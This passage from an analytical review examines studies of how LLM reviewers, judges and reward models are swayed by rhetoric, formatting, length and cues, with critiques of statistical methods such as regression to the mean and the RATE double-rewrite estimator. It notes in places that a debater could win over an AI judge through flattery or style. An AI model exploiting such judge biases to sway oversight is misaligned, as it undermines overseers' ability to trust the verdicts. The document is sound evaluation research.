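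Averaging over reviewers can also hide the effect of rewriting. Across all 12 kinds of rewrite under the standard instructions, the average change in rating was 0.003 points, but Sonnet 5 lowered its ratings by 0.22 points on average and Qwen 3.5 Flash raised its by 0.11.

### Different rewriters, reviewers and instructions

The size of the gap depended on which model did the rewriting and which instructions the reviewers followed:

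| Feature | GPT-5.5's rewrites | Opus 4.8's rewrites | Standard instructions | Strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty stance | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope framing | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Evidence framing has the largest overall effect only because of Opus 4.8's rewrites. In GPT-5.5's rewrites, novelty had a slightly larger effect. Opus may have used stronger rhetoric or changed more of the content. Either way, the ranking of the top two features depends on the rewriter, so it can't be treated as a stable finding about AI reviewers. The gap between the top three features and the rest is much more dependable, since it appears with both rewriters.

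GPT-5.5 was both a rewriter and a reviewer, but it showed no sign of favoring its own prose. Under the standard instructions, it rated its own rewrites an average of 0.05 points above the originals and Opus's rewrites 0.08 points above.

Under the strict instructions, reviewers needed concrete evidence to give a high rating and could not reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average rating of the rewrites fell from 6.30 to 4.93, and the share of originals that reached a 6 fell from 74% to about 32%. The order of the papers changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of ratings.

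Li and colleagues conclude that strict reviewing did not consistently strengthen or weaken the effects of rhetoric. They cite the average change across all the rewrites, which was +0.003 under the standard instructions and +0.020 under the strict ones. That average is a poor measure of sensitivity to rhetoric because the gains from raised versions cancel the losses from lowered ones. The gaps in the table show that sensitivity to evidence framing grew by about half under the strict instructions, and sensitivity to novelty by almost a third.

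The reviewers differed, though. The gaps below are for evidence framing in GPT-5.5's rewrites.

| Reviewer | Average rating of originals, standard | Average rating of originals, strict | Gap, standard | Gap, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.72 | 6.46 | 0.30 | 1.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 6.88 | 4.80 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.29 | 4.27 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.38 | 4.64 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
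| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.20 | 4.44 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

Gemini accounts for much of the increase, possibly because its ratings were near a ceiling under the standard instructions. It gave most originals an 8 and none a higher rating, so emphasizing the evidence could hardly raise them. The strict instructions left more room for ratings to rise, so they may have revealed an existing preference rather than created one.

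The instructions did not remove the preference, which counts against the simplest safeguard in AI debate, telling the judge to ignore presentation. Making a judge harsher does not necessarily improve it either. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) found that historical references, combined with instructions to score lower, brought models' average scores closer to human averages but made their rankings of papers agree less with human rankings.

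### Low ratings rose and high ratings fell

Li and colleagues also sorted the papers by the rating each reviewer had given the original. Under the standard instructions, papers that started at the bottom rose after all 12 kinds of rewrite, and papers that started at the top fell after all 12. The changes for evidence framing show the pattern:

| Rating of the original | Evidence raised | Evidence lowered | Gap |
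|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | +1.050 | +0.775 | 0.275 |
| 4 to 5 | +0.205 | −0.170 | 0.375 |
| 6 to 7 | +0.414 | −0.111 | 0.525 |
| 8 to 10 | −0.187 | −0.671 | 0.484 |

Noise in the first rating would make low-rated papers seem to improve and high-rated papers seem to get worse even without any rewriting, so this pattern doesn't show that rewriting helps weak papers and hurts good ones. Suppose a reviewer rates 100 equally good papers, and each has a 25% chance of getting a 5, a 50% chance of a 6 and a 25% chance of a 7. If the reviewer rates the same unchanged papers again with the same odds, the papers that first got a 5 will average about 6, as will those that first got a 7.

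| First rating | Number of papers | Average second rating | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 6 | +1 |
| 6 | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| 7 | 25 | 6 | −1 |

The papers in the first row had bad luck, which there is no reason to expect again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It appears whenever researchers select cases by a noisy measurement and then measure them again. Most combinations of paper, reviewer and instructions in the study had only one review, with repeated reviews only in a separate audit, so each first rating includes some luck. The limits of the scale have a similar effect, because a paper with the lowest rating can only stay there or rise.

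Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They call the pattern descriptive and warn readers not to treat it as an unbiased estimate of how a paper's quality changes the effect of rewriting. But they list it among the main results in their abstract without this warning.

Sorting the papers by a separate rating avoids the problem, since luck in one review doesn't carry over to another. The study includes such a comparison, because the papers also had ratings from human reviewers. In one test, the rewriters raised all six features at once, with these average changes:

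| Rating used for sorting | 1 to 3 | 4 to 5 | 6 to 7 | 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rating of the original | +1.42 | +0.51 | +0.19 | −0.88 |
| The human reviewers' average rating | +0.28 | +0.23 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

Nearly all of the pattern disappears when the papers are sorted by human ratings, as regression to the mean predicts. But the comparison isn't conclusive. The models' ratings correlated only moderately with the human ones (0.40 to 0.62), so sorting by human ratings would weaken the pattern even if a model's opinion of a paper were really linked to its response to rewriting. The last group in the human sorting also contained only three papers. A better test would have the same model review each original twice, then use one rating for sorting and the other as the baseline.

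The gap between raised and lowered versions avoids most of this problem, because both versions start from the same first rating. The gap for evidence framing was smallest among the lowest-rated papers, but that group had only 20 papers, so this is weak evidence that rhetoric can't do much for a paper the reviewer dislikes. Under the strict instructions, the group had 73 papers and a gap of 0.75, larger than the 0.64 for papers that started at 4 or 5.

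Other studies of revision can have the same problem. *LLM-REVal* (2025) selected human-written papers that three model reviewers had all scored below 6. The average score GPT-5.5 gave these papers rose from 4.99 to 5.29 after revision. If the 4.99 average came from the same scores used to select the papers, some of that increase would have occurred without any revision.

Raising all six features at once produced an average gain of 0.20 points, less than the 0.29 from emphasizing the evidence alone, so the effects of the individual features are not additive. Further rounds of rewriting, with or without feedback from a review, brought uneven and diminishing gains.

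### How far the content could have shifted

The rewriters could change the paper's wording, organization, emphasis, captions and tables. They could also present and interpret the results differently. Li and colleagues told them to keep the methods, settings, reported values, comparisons and findings, but did not require each sentence to keep its exact meaning, because they wanted to allow the widest possible change in presentation.

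Software then checked whether each rewrite had preserved the original's citations, cross-references, labels, web links, paths to image files, bibliography, and any blocks of mathematics and code it supported. If one of these had changed, the rewriter had to repair it, and the researchers discarded any version that still failed. These checks can detect a missing citation or an altered equation, but not a claim that has become stronger than it was in the original.

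The largest effects came from the kinds of rhetoric where a rewrite is most likely to change the paper's claims. Rewriters can replace long words with short ones, or number a list of contributions, without changing any claim, and those changes made little or no difference. Scope is harder to change without changing the claim, since "improves image classification" is broader than "improves classification on the three image datasets we tested", even if the experiments are the same. Novelty stance has the same problem, because "the first" is a stronger claim than "may be the first". Evidence framing falls in between, because the numbers may all remain in the tables, but the emphatic version points out which comparisons matter and leaves readers less to work out themselves.

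Factual errors in the rewrites are a less likely explanation. *PaperAnchor* (2026) planted five numbers in each paper that contradicted the rest of it. More than nine in ten reviews from every model quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the errors lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. The gap for evidence framing would be about 6 points on that scale. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different papers and scoring systems, but an occasional wrong number in a rewrite probably could not produce a gap that large.

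The reviewers' other scores help to separate a response to rhetoric from a response to altered claims. Besides the overall rating, each model scored a paper's presentation, contribution and soundness. These are the gaps between raised and lowered versions under the standard instructions:

| Feature | Presentation | Contribution | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
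| Novelty stance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Scope framing | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Presentation scores changed the least for all three features. Li and colleagues infer that AI reviewers treat confidence and emphasis as signs of scientific merit, which the clarity scores in the previous experiment also suggested.

Part of the response to scope is defensible. A claim about image classification in general is a larger contribution, if true, than a claim about three datasets, so a reviewer who gives the narrower version a lower contribution score may have read it correctly.

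The soundness scores are much harder to defend. Soundness is how well the evidence supports the claims, and the experiments were supposed to be identical in both versions. A cautious claim needs less support than a bold one, so the cautious version should have scored at least as well. Instead, soundness scores were 0.16 points higher when the paper claimed novelty more assertively and 0.07 points higher when it claimed a broader scope. Unless the rewriters also altered the evidence, the reviewers gave more credit to the version that was harder to justify.

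## Formatting, length and wording when a language model compares texts

A rewriter can add headings, lists and bold type to a text without changing its claims, so varying the formatting isolates style better than varying scope or novelty. AI answers also often differ in formatting. Chatbots often write in markdown, which uses symbols such as # and ** to mark headings and bold type.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 questions on mathematics, coding, facts, instruction following and creative writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each answer in markdown and again in plain prose. Five language models then compared the two versions and could declare a tie. A tie was always the right verdict, since the content was supposed to be identical.

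### Markdown and plain prose

Soumik's bias score is the share of comparisons that markdown won minus the share that prose won, so it runs from −1 to 1. Each pair appeared in both orders, so any tendency to pick the first answer cancels out.

| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Facts | Coding | Instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
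| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.80 | +0.85 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

Four of the five models clearly preferred markdown. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it every time. GPT-4o's average score is close to zero, but it seems to have preferred markdown for facts and prose for creative writing. Each topic had only 20 comparisons, though, and a judge choosing at random would get a score as extreme as −0.45 about once in 20 tries. Soumik ran the comparisons between April and June 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

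The differences between topics suggest that some of the preference is reasonable, a possibility Soumik acknowledges. Lists and headings can make technical steps easier to follow, but they do little for a story.

Telling the judges to reason step by step before answering weakened the preference but did not remove it. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from +0.68 to +0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from +0.76 to +0.60. Soumik also recommends formatting all answers the same way before judging them. An AI debate could do this by requiring both sides to write plain prose, but no rule that simple would make both sides sound equally confident.

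### Whether people share the preference

To see whether markdown was simply easier to read, Soumik and one volunteer went through 30 of the pairs, choosing the version they would rather read and use. The table compares their choices with the models' verdicts on the same pairs.

| Judge | Markdown | Prose | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 0% |
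| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 7% |

Llama's net score on these pairs is +0.70, compared with +0.13 for the two people, even though its 73% is fairly close to the human figure. The net scores differ because most of Llama's other verdicts were ties and only one favored prose.

Soumik concludes that four of the models are biased, and gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points around the human figure. That margin treats the 60 verdicts as independent, but they came from only two people, one of whom had designed the study. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance. Soumik excluded the results of a third volunteer, who picked the first answer all 30 times.

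The results from two readers show that not everyone strongly prefers markdown, but it would take far more readers to measure how common the preference is or how much stronger it is in models.

A larger comparison suggests the opposite. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to produce 100 pairs of answers for each of five features, including structure, length and jargon. Three people judged each pair. With ties and split votes excluded, people preferred the more structured answer in about 89.5% of pairs, and four reward models preferred it at about the same rate.

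In the published instructions for making these pairs with GPT-4o, the one for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error in the paper, but if GPT-4o did receive that instruction, the pairs don't isolate structure. Even so, the two studies together give little reason to think that models favor formatting much more than people do.

### Length and jargon

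People and reward models disagreed more about length and jargon. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%.

Researchers told GPT-4o to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but in the published example it also added some content. It turned a sentence on the benefits of exercise into a much longer one that recommended at least 30 minutes a day and mentioned the hormone cortisol. People's preference for short answers may also depend on what researchers ask them. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people thought an answer was more likely to be correct when it came with a longer explanation.

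Averaged over all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Much of this disagreement could be noise in the human verdicts. The published agreement rates imply that the three people were unanimous on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a majority, compared with 14% if they had picked at random between the two answers and a tie. People clearly preferred shorter answers overall, but their majority verdict on a single pair is a poor standard for judging a model.

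Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on examples in which the longer answer lost. The models' preference for length fell by 15.2 percentage points, but their disagreement with the human majority fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which chose the version that flattered or agreed with the user about 75 to 85% of the time. People chose it about 50% of the time. A debater could exploit such a preference by flattering the judge. However, agreeing with someone's opinion changes content as well as tone.

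Soumik changed length in two ways. The first test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to elaborate without adding facts, to expand answers from an average of 64 words to 178. The table's second and third columns give the net preference for the longer text under the basic prompt and under the step-by-step reasoning prompt. In the second test, Soumik cut 25 long answers to about 40% of their length, and the last column shows how often the judges chose the complete answer.

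| Judge | Longer text, basic prompt | Longer text, step-by-step prompt | Complete answer over cut one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored longer text. Claude's score of −0.12 is weak evidence for Soumik's description of it as preferring concise answers. The score reflects a difference of only six pairs out of 50, and with so few pairs, chance alone can move a score by nearly 0.3 in either direction. Step-by-step reasoning weakened the preference for markdown but did not reduce the preference for length.

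Also, in 16 of the 50 pairs, the rewrite that was meant to be longer came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored the verdicts by actual length, so in those pairs the original counted as the longer text. The scores therefore don't measure the effect of padding alone.

The results for the cut answers provide little evidence about a preference for length, because a judge that values completeness and a judge that likes long texts would both choose the full answer. The results do show that the models did not ignore the difference.

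### Style that reverses a correct verdict

None of these pairs had a correct side, so they can't show whether style leads to mistakes. RM-Bench can, because it pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in three styles. Liu and colleagues used it on nearly 40 reward models in 2024, and *AdaJudge* (2026), which proposes a method for building reward models, still uses it.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the highest average score, chose the correct answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the richer style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the incorrect answer had the richer style. In the last condition, its accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in coding, where software had checked which answers were correct.

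The same model averaged 95.7% on safety questions across all three conditions, compared with 60.6% in mathematics. In the safety pairs, one answer typically refuses a request and the other complies, which is easy to see, whereas a mathematical mistake can be a single wrong step in a long solution. Style seems to matter most when the judge can't easily find the difference in content.

Richer formatting and greater length don't help an answer with every judge. SOLAR 10.7B, a language model that Liu and colleagues used as a reward model, was right 57.5% of the time when the correct answer had the richer style and 69.4% when the incorrect one did.

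Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, counted the reversals directly. Their test, JudgeBiasBench, starts with pairs of answers for which people had already said which was better. Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers, removing a feature such as confident wording from the better one and adding it to the worse one. Each judge compared the original pair and the rewritten pair. The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

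bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that went from right to wrong ÷ verdicts that were right at first

The table gives this rate, in percent, for four of the 12 features and eight of the 18 judges. The last two judges are reward models.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Assertive wording | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
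| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 22.3 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 22.2 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 14.9 |
| Skywork-Reward V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 | 4.7 |

For all eight judges, length and formatting reversed more verdicts than emotional tone did, and in nearly every case they reversed more than assertive wording did. Newer models generally did better. The two Skywork models have the same size and base model, but formatting reversed less than half as many correct verdicts in the newer one as in the older one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more and better training data.

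Accuracy on the original pairs predicted these reversals poorly. Another reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate as Skywork-Reward V2 (83.1% vs. 83.0%), but its overall bias sensitivity rate was about twice as high (23.3% vs. 11.4%).

A weakness of the measure is that it counts only verdicts that go from right to wrong. Over all 12 features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right about 3,777 of the 4,504 original pairs. After the style changes, 384 of those verdicts became wrong, which gives the rate of 10.2%. But 291 wrong verdicts became right, so its accuracy fell by only 2.1 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts became wrong and 118 became right, so its accuracy fell by 21.5 points. Some of Claude's reversals were probably the random changes that occur whenever a model judges the same pair twice.

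The measured loss of accuracy may in turn be too low because of how Zhou and colleagues checked the rewrites. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge each rewritten pair and kept the pair only if Gemini's verdict matched the original human choice. For length, this left 291 of 500 pairs. The filter removes rewrites that made the better answer worse, but it also removes pairs in which the new style misled Gemini, so the remaining pairs are those that were still easy for a strong model.

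"Right" in this test also means what people preferred, and they had seen only the original answers. Shortening the better answer can remove what made it better, so some reversals in the length column may be reasonable responses to the lost content. RM-Bench is stronger evidence here because one answer in each mathematics or coding pair is correct, although its short versions also omit content.

Despite these problems, both tests show that style can turn correct verdicts into wrong ones, especially when the judge is weak or the error is hard to see, and both conditions may hold in an AI debate.

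### Notes and citations that carry information

JudgeBiasBench is meant to preserve which answer is better. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) define bias more broadly, as any systematic change in score when an answer's facts and logic stay the same. Seven language models scored answers to 4,500 questions, one answer at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10. Xu and colleagues then used seven kinds of cue to make favorable and unfavorable versions of each answer.

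The table shows how five of the cues changed the average score from Llama 3.1 8B, which was 5.84 for the unaltered answers. The other two cues concern who wrote the answer.

| Cue | Favorable version | Change | Unfavorable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier reviews | Note that most reviewers liked the answer | −0.46 | Note that most reviewers disliked it | −1.56 |
| Citations | Invented academic reference | +0.02 | Note that no cited source supports the claims | −0.79 |
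| Revision | Note that the answer was carefully revised | +0.77 | Note that no human has reviewed it | −0.57 |
| Length | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shortened text | −0.60 |
| Tone | Scholarly wording | +0.17 | Emotional wording | −0.07 |

Unfavorable cues lowered every judge's average score, by amounts ranging from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favorable cues raised it by at most 0.24 points, even when Xu and colleagues left out the two kinds of favorable cue that had lowered scores. The pattern was similar in research papers, where hedges drew a penalty and boosters had a weak effect.

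But the first three cues in the table add information. If a judge can't check an answer, a report that most reviewers disliked it is a good reason to lower the score, and the judge can't know that the report is made up. An invented reference is a different problem because it makes the answer worse. A judge that recognized the fake should lower the score, but this definition would treat only a judge that missed it as unbiased.

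The judges may also have had unusually little else to rely on, because the prompts that Xu and colleagues print have a place for the answer but none for the question. If they used the prompts in this form, a judge had to score an answer such as "(B)" without seeing the options.

To check whether the judges were responding sensibly to evidence, Xu and colleagues had graduate students compare 250 pairs of original and altered answers for four of the cues, including reviews and citations. The students rated overall quality between 2.96 and 2.99 on a scale where 3 meant that the two versions were equally good. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models overreacted to the cues.

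However, the students had an easier task. They saw both versions and could tell that only the note had changed, so they didn't need to rely on it. Each model saw only one version. A fairer comparison would give each person one version and ask for a score from 1 to 10.

However, a note about good reviews lowered Llama's score by 0.46 points, which counts against the idea that the model was sensibly weighing the evidence. Perhaps the note looked out of place in an answer, or seemed like an attempt to influence the judge. A neutral note would help separate the effect of a note's content from the effect of having a note at all, but all the notes were either favorable or unfavorable.

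Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how these cues act inside a model. They found patterns of internal activity that accompanied the altered scores. Adding such a pattern while the model read an unaltered answer changed the score as the cue had, and subtracting it while the model read an altered answer moved the score back toward normal. This is good evidence of how the cues work, but it can't show that the model is wrong to respond to them, because a justified response to a bad review would also come from some pattern of internal activity.

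Length and tone are the cues closest to pure style. Changing the tone moved Llama's scores by less than 0.2 points in either direction. Shortening the text had a larger effect, but shortening can also remove useful explanation.

### Web passages with opposing answers

An older experiment did include a neutral note and found no benefit from changes of style. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected web passages that gave opposing answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, each read one passage answering yes and one answering no, and had to answer the question using only those passages.

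A passage's win rate is the share of these pairings in which the model gave the answer that passage supported. Wan and colleagues paired each passage with at least five opponents, in both orders. They then had an early Claude model edit the passages that supported "yes". As a control, they made a version that added only the words "Thanks for reading!" and compared its win rate with those of the other edited versions.

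Adding scientific references or making the text more objective, technical or confident left the win rate about the same or lowered it. Edits that tied the text more closely to the question raised the win rate. One of the most effective edits added an opening line stating that the text was about the question.

The difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the strong preferences for markdown and length. Soumik's judges had to say which text was better when the texts differed only in style, while the models in this experiment had to say which answer was correct and could weigh the different facts in the two passages.

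When Wan and colleagues asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was, the ratings had little connection with the win rates. A model may therefore rate a text as convincing but not follow it when answering a question.

The experiment may also have underestimated the benefits of style. Several of the style edits rewrote the entire passage, which gave an early model many chances to lose details or make the prose worse. The control left the passage intact, so it can't correct for that damage. Some of the edits for relevance also changed content, such as one that added a sentence explicitly stating the passage's position.

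Judging a debate is closer to this task than to grading, because the judge has to decide which of two opposing cases is right. But both debaters would address the question directly, so neither would gain much from seeming more relevant. If the judge couldn't find the flaw in the wrong case, style could still decide the verdict, as it often did in RM-Bench's mathematics problems.

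## Rewriting twice to cancel accidental changes

A language model that rewrites a text nearly always makes changes it wasn't asked to make. When Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to shorten film reviews and change nothing else, it also deleted stray formatting code. In other texts, it corrected typos, tidied the layout and made the tone slightly formal. When a text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it, until the researchers told it to rewrite the question instead.

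A judge that prefers tidy prose will score a tidier rewrite higher, regardless of how the intended feature changed. Reber and colleagues' method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), has GPT-4o rewrite the text a second time to undo the intended change. It then compares the two rewrites, so the effects of GPT-4o's accidental changes should cancel out.

### Three estimates of one effect

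The plain comparison involves no rewriting:

average score of texts with the feature − average score of texts without it

It therefore includes the effects of any other differences between the two groups.

The other two estimates use rewriting. In the table, R(y) is the judge's score for text y, add(y) is a rewrite that adds the feature, and remove(y) is a rewrite that takes it away.

| Estimate | Original has the feature | Original lacks the feature |
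|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(remove(y)) | R(add(y)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(add(remove(y))) − R(remove(y)) | R(add(y)) − R(remove(add(y))) |

With a single rewrite, the original text's score is compared with the score of its rewrite. The double-rewrite method rewrites the text a second time, starting from the first rewrite, and compares the scores of the two rewrites, so the original's score isn't used. Averaging the difference over all texts gives the treatment effect. Reber and colleagues also report separate averages for texts that started with the feature and texts that started without it, because removing a feature may have a larger effect than adding it.

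In their main example, the feature is whether a film review opens with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score. They added typos to the reviews that did. GPT-4o had to change only the opening, but it fixed the typos too:

| Version | Opening words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | −5.6 |

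The single rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if opening with a vowel lowered the review's score by two points. The double rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct.

For an individual text, the double rewrite can also be less accurate than the single rewrite. Another review had no typos and opened with "My girlfriend". GPT-4o changed this to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend", and the three versions scored −5.2, −5.2 and −5.1. The single rewrite correctly gives zero, while the double rewrite gives −0.1. RATE is only guaranteed to cancel such errors on average.

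### Why the errors cancel

RATE assumes that accidental changes don't depend on the direction of rewriting, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it adds the feature as when it removes it. It also assumes that accidental details change the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the feature.

A score is then the sum of two parts, S and A. S depends on the feature and on things that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic. A depends on details that rewriting may change, such as typos. For a text that starts with the feature, the estimates are:

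single rewrite = (S with feature − S without) + (A of original − A of first rewrite)

double rewrite = (S with feature − S without) + (A of second rewrite − A of first rewrite)

The first bracket is the treatment effect. If accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, A has the same average in both rewrites, so the last bracket of the double rewrite averages to zero. In the single rewrite, the last bracket contains the whole effect of GPT-4o's tidying. Because the two parts add up, an effect measured on tidy rewrites also holds for the untidy originals.

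Rewriting twice can work even if GPT-4o doesn't fix every typo. In one review full of typos, it corrected only the first sentence. The remaining typos appeared in both rewrites, and the double rewrite gave an effect of 0.0002, compared with −0.0098 for the single rewrite.

The single rewrite isn't always wrong on average either. Its error has opposite signs for texts that start with the feature and texts that start without it. In this invented example, extra length is worth 0.1 points and GPT-4o's tidying is worth 0.5:

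| Originals | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Long | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Half short, half long | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 80% short, 20% long | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With equal numbers of short and long texts, the errors cancel and a single rewrite happens to give the right estimate. This works only if the short and long originals are equally untidy, which researchers can rarely assume.

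### Tests with known answers

Reber and colleagues tested the three estimates where they knew what the answer should be. In the typo experiment, the plain comparison and the single rewrite both showed a penalty for opening with a vowel, and the penalty grew as the researchers put typos into more words, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero.

Another test used a sentiment classifier instead of the reward model. The classifier scores how positive a text is, so length should hardly affect its score. The researchers drew about 9,000 film reviews in 11 different mixes, ranging from one where length and sentiment were unrelated to one where every positive review was long and every negative one short. The plain comparison's estimate of length's effect changed greatly with the mix. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but fell further below it as the link between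 length and sentiment grew stronger, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero throughout.

The researchers also measured how helpfulness affected scores from the reward model ArmoRM, using about 5,000 answers in which they varied the link between helpfulness and complexity. The true effect size is unknown, but it shouldn't depend on the mix of answers. The estimate from the plain comparison rose as the link grew stronger. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and the double rewrite's estimate varied less than the single rewrite's.

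These are good tests of whether RATE removes errors caused by differences between the originals. They are much weaker tests of the assumption that direction doesn't matter, because fixing typos is unrelated to opening vowels, and a sentiment classifier should mostly ignore any facts that GPT-4o adds when it lengthens a review.

Reber and colleagues suggest using the same kind of test to check whether rewriting errors cancel, since an estimate that changes with the mix must contain an error. But an error that occurs every time GPT-4o lengthens a text would shift the estimate by the same amount in every mix, so the test would not detect it.

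### Length bias in real reward models

When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to three reward models, the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than in the plain comparison, while the effect of positive sentiment was larger. They conclude that the apparent preference for long answers may be mainly an artifact of plain comparisons.

The developers of one of the three models had tried to correct several biases in another, including a bias toward length. RATE suggests that they achieved less than the plain comparison implies, and that they may have introduced a penalty for complexity.

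Reber and colleagues give the size of these effects only in charts, but they also print eight randomly chosen answers from a collection of everyday questions, with scores from ArmoRM. Averaging those scores shows how a preference for length can nearly disappear:

| Originals | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 (lengthened) | 0.134 (shortened again) |
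| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 (shortened) | 0.114 (lengthened again) |

Long answers have an advantage of 0.014 in the plain comparison, 0.019 with the single rewrite, and 0.002 with the double rewrite. The short answers scored 0.025 higher after two rewrites than at the start, even though GPT-4o had shortened them again. Most of the apparent reward for length was therefore a reward for something else that GPT-4o had changed. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect, but the pattern matches the main result.

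However, Bharadwaj and colleagues also used double rewriting, and their reward models still preferred longer answers overall.

### Errors that depend on direction

RATE's first assumption is also least plausible for length. A model tends to add content when it lengthens an answer and remove content when it shortens one. If lengthening adds facts worth 0.3 points in the invented example and shortening removes them, the double rewrite gives 0.4 instead of 0.1. The error has the same sign for short and long originals, so averaging can't remove it.

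Accidental changes can also differ between lengthening and shortening. One of the printed answers, which explains why shaking your limbs feels good after a stretch, originally included a placeholder for a web link. GPT-4o kept the placeholder when it lengthened the answer and dropped it when it shortened the answer again. The original scored 0.113, the longer version 0.127 and the final version 0.138. Comparing the longer version with the original (the single rewrite) suggests that length raised the score by 0.013, but comparing it with the final version (the double rewrite) suggests that length lowered the score by 0.011. The missing placeholder may not be the whole reason, since the final version is also more concise than the original. But a judge that gives lower scores to answers with stray links could produce this result without responding to length.

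More seriously, a second rewrite can't restore information that the first one deleted. In one test of helpfulness, the original answer listed five hit songs with their chart positions. GPT-4o was told to make it less helpful and wrote "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When told to make that version more helpful, it wrote a friendlier introduction but still listed no songs. The score fell from 0.102 to 0.059 and recovered only to 0.068.

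The same thing happened in other examples. Reber and colleagues print eight more random examples from the same test, seven of which started out as helpful answers. The average score of those seven fell from 0.140 to 0.103 when GPT-4o made them less helpful, and was 0.102 after it tried to make them helpful again. The scores probably stayed low because the second rewrites were not very helpful. In one example, GPT-4o had reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking." When it tried to improve this, it asked the reader for more details. Taken at face value, the double rewrite would imply that helpfulness has no effect on ArmoRM's scores.

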